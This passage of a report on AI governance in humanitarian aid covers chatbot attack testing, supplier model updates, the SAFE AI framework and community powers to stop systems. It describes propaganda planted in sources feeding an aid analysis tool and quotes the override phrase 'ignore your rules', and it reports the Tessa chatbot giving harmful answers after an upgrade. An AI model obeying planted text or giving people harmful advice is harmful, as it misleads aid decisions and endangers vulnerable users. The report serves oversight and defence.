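Even a perfect test score leaves some risk. If the chatbot resisted all of 300 independent attempts, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts of the same kind might still succeed up to ten times. The chatbot should therefore not have access to anything the agency could not risk exposing, such as a list of where people are hiding.

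### When the supplier changes the model

Test results apply to the version of the model that the agency tested. Coppi's study for the digital rights group Access Now draws on 70 interviews with people in aid, government, academia, business and related fields. It found that AI often enters aid organisations through updates and add-ons to software they already use, without a formal decision to adopt it. Procurement rules designed for one-off purchases do little to control a product that keeps changing.

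Coppi's main example comes from a charity outside the aid sector. The start-up X2AI had developed a chatbot called Karim for displaced young people in Lebanon, but it remained a prototype. The company later changed its name to Cass, and the US National Eating Disorders Association began using the chatbot under the name Tessa. At first, Tessa gave only replies that experts had written in advance. After the company added generative AI in an upgrade, Tessa began giving potentially harmful answers that the experts had not written.

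The association took Tessa down in 2023. Cass said its contract allowed the upgrade, while the association's leaders said nobody had told them about it and they would not have approved it. The association could still turn Tessa off, but it did not learn that it needed to until people had received the answers. Mandefro found that aid organisations have no agreed way to decide whether the developer, the agency or the funder is responsible when AI contributes to harm.

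At a Geneva panel described in CDAC Network's *Governance, procurement and the frontline*, Coppi said that AI had also entered public authorities' asylum-processing systems through updates instead of public tenders. An applicant could hardly object to an automated tool that officials had not knowingly bought.

A model that is better overall can still do worse at a particular job, and detecting a small decline requires scoring many answers. Suppose a new version lowered Signpost's pass rate from 77% to 72%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standard, staff would need to score about 1,200 answers from each version. The 2024 pilot worked in 11 languages, and checking the new version separately in each would take 13,200 answers, or 440 hours at two minutes per answer. Without advance notice of the change, the agency would have to do this work while the new model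 was already advising people.

The company can also change the ranking. In October 2026, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling an action's side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz reports an AI assessment that this makes little practical difference, since users could already authorise such effects. But an agency that had relied on the old text would have had to check whether the change affected it.

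An agency could protect itself from unwanted updates to a model, or its withdrawal, by running the model on its own computers. Mandefro notes that the Norwegian Refugee Council uses self-hosted infrastructure to depend less on suppliers and protect its data. Coppi reports that the UN's computing centre now offers hosting to UN agencies. Signpost publishes most of its software under an open licence, so another organisation could continue that part of the service, but Signpost still depends on models that private companies build and maintain.

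Self-hosting also has drawbacks. Mandefro warns that maintaining and coordinating open software can cost small charities as much as a commercial licence, or more. DEEP, an analysis platform that aid organisations built for themselves, closed when its funding ended. The agency also loses a possible safeguard, because no supplier is watching for misuse if a ministry seizes the computers. For most agencies, the more realistic option is probably a commercial model with a tested backup and a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes.

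### Propaganda in an aid analysis tool

A party without access to the model or its rules can still influence the output by planting false information in the sources. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the non-profit Data Friendly Space used its GANNET SituationHub to summarise the crisis for aid workers. The tool retrieves documents and uses a language model to combine them, much like Signpost's assistant. People select the sources, but the software automatically takes in new material from them.

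Some of that material was government propaganda written in the style of ordinary crisis reports. Mahanta and Johnson explain in *Beyond the algorithm* that the tool could not tell the difference. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, which supports aid agencies in the country, noticed the propaganda during a manual review. Staff at Data Friendly Space then overrode the software and excluded the propaganda.

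Mahanta and Johnson write that this kept the propaganda out of the analysis that would inform aid decisions, but that the propaganda had entered the tool's output before anyone caught it. Staff may have removed it from an early version. The organisation's own team wrote the article, which gives no figures for how long the material remained or how many people saw it. The episode is therefore better evidence that the danger exists than that human review reliably stops it.

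The chain of command offers little protection against this kind of interference. The model should recognise "ignore your rules" in a document as an order from someone without authority, but if the document falsely claims that a town has received enough food, the model is supposed to use the claim, because the document is there to supply facts. An agency could require two independent sources for claims that affect who gets aid, although several news sites may repeat the same official statement. Someone who knows the area can often detect this repetition sooner than a rule can.

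Ordinary mistakes can do similar damage. The tool once cited a UNICEF document for Myanmar but took the information from a similar report on Cameroon, because the source was mislabelled. In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, it combined Gaza and the West Bank into one assessment, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were. Editors could correct individual reports, but the technical team had to reconfigure the tool to analyse each governorate separately to prevent the error from recurring.

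Authorities can also shape the output without planting anything or issuing an instruction, when an agency writes rules in anticipation of how they would react. Data Friendly Space decided that the tool should not name certain organisations in its Palestinian reports, to protect staff and preserve access and relations with de facto authorities. Mahanta and Johnson acknowledge that this makes the reports less accurate. A note that the report omits some names for security reasons would at least keep readers from taking it for a full account.

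## The aid sector's own rules: the SAFE AI framework of 2026

Aid agencies generally set the rules for their own AI, as Data Friendly Space did when it decided which organisations its analysis tool should leave unnamed. SAFE AI, a voluntary framework published in May 2026, offers them a common set of rules that covers a system from the first idea to its retirement. Its documents are inconsistent on whether affected people can stop a system.

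### Who wrote it and who paid

CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory built SAFE AI. CDAC Network is an international alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises. The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Michael Tjalve, a former chief AI architect at Microsoft Philanthropies, founded Humanitarian AI Advisory.

The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) paid for the work. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) discloses that one of its five authors, Sarah Spencer, is now deputy head of the FCDO's international technology department. In the foreword, two FCDO directors urge other donors to align their requirements with SAFE AI. The funder therefore has an interest in the text, particularly in the passage that lets donors require an agency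 to retire a system.

The case for common rules is that people in a crisis often depend on several agencies at once and cannot tell whether the agencies' AI systems meet the same standard. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that agencies cannot solve this problem with separate policies. However, SAFE AI creates no legal duties and does not certify anyone.

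CDAC Network replaced version 1.1 of the framework with version 1.2 in August 2026. Its web page *SAFE AI* gives the date but lists no changes. The page still describes three risk tiers, four stages and compulsory community involvement for the riskiest systems. *SAFE AI Framework*, the download page for version 1.2 by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, still calls for contract terms on audits, model changes and exit. The detailed passages discussed below, including those on who may stop a system, come from version 1.1, so an agency should check the current wording before relying on them.

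### Three tiers and four gates

An agency starts by placing its system in a tier.

| Tier | What the AI does | Usual time for the process | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Gives staff advice that is easy to reverse | 1 to 2 days | A short impact assessment and a short public record |
| 2, enhanced | Influences priorities, targeting or operations, with human oversight | 1 to 2 weeks | Full assessment, technical checks and some community involvement |
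| 3, high-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies | As tier 2, plus compulsory co-design, ongoing monitoring and probably outside specialists |

*Co-design* means that affected people help make decisions about the system instead of only giving their opinions. The public record, called a Transparency Card, lists what the system does, its risks, who is responsible for it and every later decision about it.

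The tiers overlap. Lebanon's formula for choosing refugee families influenced targeting under human oversight, which fits tier 2, but it also directly affected who received cash, which fits tier 3. Agencies should choose the higher tier when in doubt, so the formula would count as high-risk. The framework counts rule-based systems as AI, so it would cover the formula despite its simplicity.

SAFE AI applies less well to data sharing. McElhinney and colleagues state that it is not a data governance framework, so most of the rules on handing refugees' fingerprints to a government would have to come from elsewhere. They do ask agencies to consider whether someone could use the data against the people it describes.

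Each of the four stages ends in a "decision gate", where the agency must decide whether to go on. At the concept and design gates, the agency uses an impact assessment, and at the third it tests the finished system before launch. It should pause, redesign or stop if it cannot fix certain faults, such as giving people no way to challenge a harmful result or leaving nobody clearly responsible. Another fault is using AI mainly because of cost pressure, without clear evidence that it will help people. If applied strictly, this condition would rule out many projects, because falling budgets drive much of the interest in humanitarian AI.

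The fourth gate applies for as long as the system runs, and every review at this gate must lead to one of five recorded outcomes. The examples in the table are invented and concern a system that ranks households for food aid.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Continue without change | Error rates are within the agreed limits for every group |
| Make an operational adjustment | Staff have stopped overriding bad scores, so the agency retrains them |
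| Escalate to the supplier | A software update has made scores for herding families less accurate |
| Pause | Whole villages are missing from the list and nobody knows why |
| Decommission | The agency cannot make the ranking fair with any data it can obtain |

Busy or community-facing systems in tiers 2 and 3 need a formal review at least every three months. Systems that generate text or act on their own need a monthly human check. A complaint, a model update or a change in the crisis should prompt an immediate review. Without an immediate review, a fault that begins just after a quarterly review could affect three monthly food distributions.

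The agency sets its performance limits before launch, which makes a bad result harder to excuse later, but it chooses those limits itself. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) leaves standard limits for humanitarian work to a later phase of the project. In 2018, Lebanon's formula missed about 27% of the families it was meant to find, so it would have passed with a limit of 30% and failed with one of 20%.

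For AI agents, the framework also requires a tested "kill switch", a complete log of actions and clear limits on what the agent may do without permission. These requirements do not specify who may use the switch.

### Who may stop a system

| Party | Its role in SAFE AI version 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Accountable senior owner, a named person in the agency | Decides among all five outcomes |
| Oversight body, such as the agency's risk committee | Approves the launch, can pause or stop deployment, and runs later reviews |
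| Affected people | Can require a pause or stop in some passages, but only trigger a review in others |
| Donors | Can make decommissioning a condition of funding |
| Suppliers | Have duties under their contracts, but no stated say in the decision |
| Regulators | Receive reports of incidents and keep their legal powers |
| Host governments | Have no role beyond their laws and regulators |

The oversight body and the senior owner both work inside the agency, so they should be able to settle an overlap between their powers. The position of affected people is less clear, because the main framework mentions community "rights to consultation and veto" but gives the senior owner authority over every outcome at the final gate.

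The tools guidance is inconsistent too. It lists community authority to make a system pause or stop among the things AI adds to existing practice. But its instructions for running a system mention only the authority to trigger a review, and its concept-stage instructions tell the agency to determine whether communities will have even that. The guidance also allows the agency to make some decisions alone, provided it says so and explains why.

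These passages can be reconciled if affected people can order a pause that the senior owner must carry out. After a review, the owner would choose whether to repair, restart or retire the system. This reading gives the word "veto" some meaning and leaves the final decision with the person accountable for it.

An agency could also read the same passages to mean that people may ask for a stop during a review but the owner may refuse. The guidance says communities need a way to escalate broken commitments, but it does not name a body that could overrule the owner. An agency under pressure to keep a programme running will probably prefer this weaker reading. CDAC Network could settle this by stating that a community's request suspends a tier 3 system until the review ends.

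It would also have to define what counts as a community's request. The guidance gives sensible advice on including marginalised people and protecting participants from reprisals, but it does not specify how much support a request to stop a system would need. In the Rohingya camps, the authorities could intimidate the leaders who might have made such a request.

The strongest protection for affected people applies before launch. Under the guidance, an agency should not deploy a tier 3 system unless it can give those people real influence over whether the system is built and how it operates. Yet McElhinney and colleagues write that genuine co-design is very rare in the sector. If agencies followed the rule today, they would launch few tier 3 systems.

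Under the guidance, agencies should add co-design to systems already in use, even if they can no longer restructure them. This avoids cutting off people who depend on those systems. But it is more lenient towards an agency that launched without consulting anyone than towards one still planning, which could encourage agencies to launch before consulting.

A donor may require an adequate response in return for continued funding only when harm appears and the agency cannot show such a response. If nobody can reduce the harm, the donor may require the agency to decommission the system. The shutdown of FEWS NET in 2025 would not have met this test, because it did not rest on any finding of harm. The framework is voluntary, so it cannot prevent a donor from withdrawing its money for other reasons. Its section on donors also does not require them to pay for a replacement.

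SAFE AI gives host governments a small role because of the principle of independence, which McElhinney and colleagues interpret to mean that the agency should keep the power to pause, change or retire its systems. Giving ministries a formal right to stop a ranking would invite political orders, though they give such orders anyway. Some of their objections are legitimate, such as when a hunger map reveals where troops are camped. SAFE AI has no procedure for receiving a government's request, assessing its reasons and recording the answer, so country staff would have to improvise one.

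### The consultation in Kakuma

In December 2024, researchers asked refugees in Kenya what part they wanted to play in decisions about AI. They worked with FilmAid Kenya, a charity that had spent years in Kakuma refugee camp, and with trained local facilitators. According to McElhinney and colleagues, 193 people from Kakuma and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement took part in structured focus groups. The exercise was a pilot, and the researchers did not launch an AI system as part of it.

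Participants wanted a say because the decisions would affect them. One said that AI would need information about the community's culture to follow local norms. The researchers concluded that imbalances of power were a larger obstacle to real participation than a lack of knowledge about AI. These imbalances were between people who receive aid and those who provide it, and between technical experts and people with direct experience of a crisis. Agencies had sometimes ignored what people told them in earlier consultations.

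Focus groups can reveal how consultation fails but not how often, and the published summary gives no figures for how many participants felt ignored. The researchers were also not independent of SAFE AI, since CDAC Network's *Community of Practice* lists the resulting paper, *From experimentation to engagement*, as work by the network and its colleagues. The study could not test whether a community veto works because the refugees had no live system to stop.

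Still, the findings are relevant to the unclear passages about stopping a system. If agencies have ignored people's views before, they could also ignore the result of a review, but a power to pause the system would be harder to ignore. The findings also suggest that teaching people about AI, as the tools guidance recommends, will achieve little unless agencies let them act on what they learn.

The guidance tells agencies to pay participants for their time and to budget for translation and facilitators. A small charity may find this expensive, but without payment, the people who can least afford to miss a day's work are the most likely to stay away.

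### Contracts with suppliers

An agency has the most bargaining power just before it signs a contract, so McElhinney and colleagues want it to settle three matters by then.

The first is the right to audit. The agency, or a qualified outsider acting for it, should be able to inspect the model's documentation, the origin of its training data, its logs and its performance throughout the contract and for a set period afterwards. A short clause is enough in tier 1. Contracts in tiers 2 and 3 should also set how often audits happen and allow the agency to share the findings with a body that serves the whole sector.

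Suppliers should also report changes to the model and explain how they might affect accuracy, bias or risk. For high-risk or community-facing systems, the agency should be able to delay an update until it has assessed the effects. A reporting requirement might have alerted the charity behind the Tessa chatbot to the upgrade its leaders say they never heard about. But the framework's list of minimum contract terms does not set a notice period, so a supplier could comply by notifying the agency the day before an update.

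The exit terms should let the agency take its data in a usable format and obtain the system's documentation, and should require the supplier to delete any remaining data by an agreed date. Agencies should assume that at some point funding will end, a supplier will leave the market or politics will change. Without these terms, an agency might keep a bad system because leaving would mean losing its records.

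An agency should treat a supplier's refusal of the minimum terms as a reason not to buy. A large UN agency may be able to insist on the terms, but a local charity buying a standard subscription probably cannot. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that organisations act together to press the dominant suppliers. A shared framework could help, because a supplier that would ignore one charity's request might accept a clause that fifty customers ask for in the same words.

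Agencies that run a freely available model on their own computers have no supplier to hold to a contract. Under the tools guidance, they should record the exact version, make someone responsible for updates and decide in advance who would withdraw the model if it caused harm. They can delay an update for as long as they like, but nobody else will warn them of a fault.

### Arranging an alternative first

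SAFE AI requires an agency to plan for retiring a tier 2 or tier 3 system before building it. The agency must consider what would lead it to retire the system, what would replace the service, who would delete the data and by when, and what effects might remain afterwards. When it retires the system, it must record the reason and the alternative, and tell people how it will protect their access to aid during the change.

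An agency could satisfy these rules with an untested plan, such as writing "staff will use paper lists" on the Transparency Card even if the lists were five years out of date. It could meet Mushkani's stricter standard of a tested fallback by running one distribution a year from its backup list and counting the families missed.

The duty to warn people can also conflict with the duty to protect them. Under the framework, people who depend on a system should receive notice before it is paused or retired. But if a chatbot is sending families down a dangerous road, the agency should block the advice at once and explain afterwards. Advance notice makes more sense when an unfair ranking still gets food to many people, because the agency can use the time to prepare another list.

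Stopping a system may not end the harm it has caused. One expert whom McElhinney and colleagues consulted said the sector should think about an AI system's "afterlife" as well as its life cycle. A family that a ranking wrongly excluded may have sold its animals to buy food, and will not get them back when the agency turns the ranking off. The required plan calls for agencies to monitor such after-effects but does not require them to compensate anyone.

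### Other standards on the same question

The Core Humanitarian Standard is the aid sector's general code of accountability. SAFE AI draws on three of its commitments, which McElhinney and colleagues summarise as making aid appropriate, participatory and accountable. Refugees who object to an AI ranking could cite these commitments to demand a hearing or an answer to a complaint, but not to halt the ranking. SAFE AI's veto would go further than these commitments if agencies adopted the stronger reading of it.

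McElhinney and colleagues also briefly mention guidance from the ICRC, OCHA and UNHCR. They say the ICRC and OCHA call for higher standards of accountability and harm prevention when agencies use AI in a crisis, while UNHCR stresses community trust and respect for people's data. Such principles can help an agency judge whether a system should stop, but they do not specify who may give the order.

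SAFE AI leaves large agencies' existing arrangements in place. Its guidance for organisations with mature AI policies is to work through the framework once to find gaps, then use the Transparency Card to make their systems comparable with others. At UNHCR, for example, the power to stop a system would still depend mainly on the agency's own rules.

### Agencies still judge themselves

SAFE AI's documents say the framework differs from self-assessment because an outside group sets the standard. But McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that, for now, agencies "monitor themselves, sign off their own deployments, and decide on their own continuation". The framework does require an agency to separate the team that builds a system from the body that approves it. This should catch some mistakes, but the team and the approving body work for the same organisation and may share an interest in keeping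 a donor happy.

A planned second phase, which still needs funding, would create an independent body to audit AI systems for the whole sector, free for organisations in the Global South. Independent auditors already certify aid agencies against the Core Humanitarian Standard, so the sector has some experience to build on.

The plans describe a body that would review and report, and do not mention any power to stop a system. If an agency ignored a bad audit, its donors would be the most likely to act, perhaps by refusing further funding until the problem was fixed. Independent audits could therefore increase donors' power over a system more than the power of the people it affects. To avoid this, the auditors could report to affected people and donors at the same time, and investigate complaints sent directly from a camp.

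There is little public evidence that agencies have adopted SAFE AI. Many took part in the consultations, but this did not commit them to adopting the framework. ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable* reports that more than 40 experts attended a launch event in London in March 2025 and another 50 joined online. The download page for version 1.2 includes an invitation to adopt the framework but lists no organisations that have done so.

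Agencies have had only a few months to act, and a tier 3 assessment can take much longer. Because the framework requires agencies to publish a Transparency Card before launching a system, counting the published cards would be a simple way to measure adoption. If each card also named who outside the agency could order a pause and recorded every attempt to do so, readers could see how agencies interpret the community veto.
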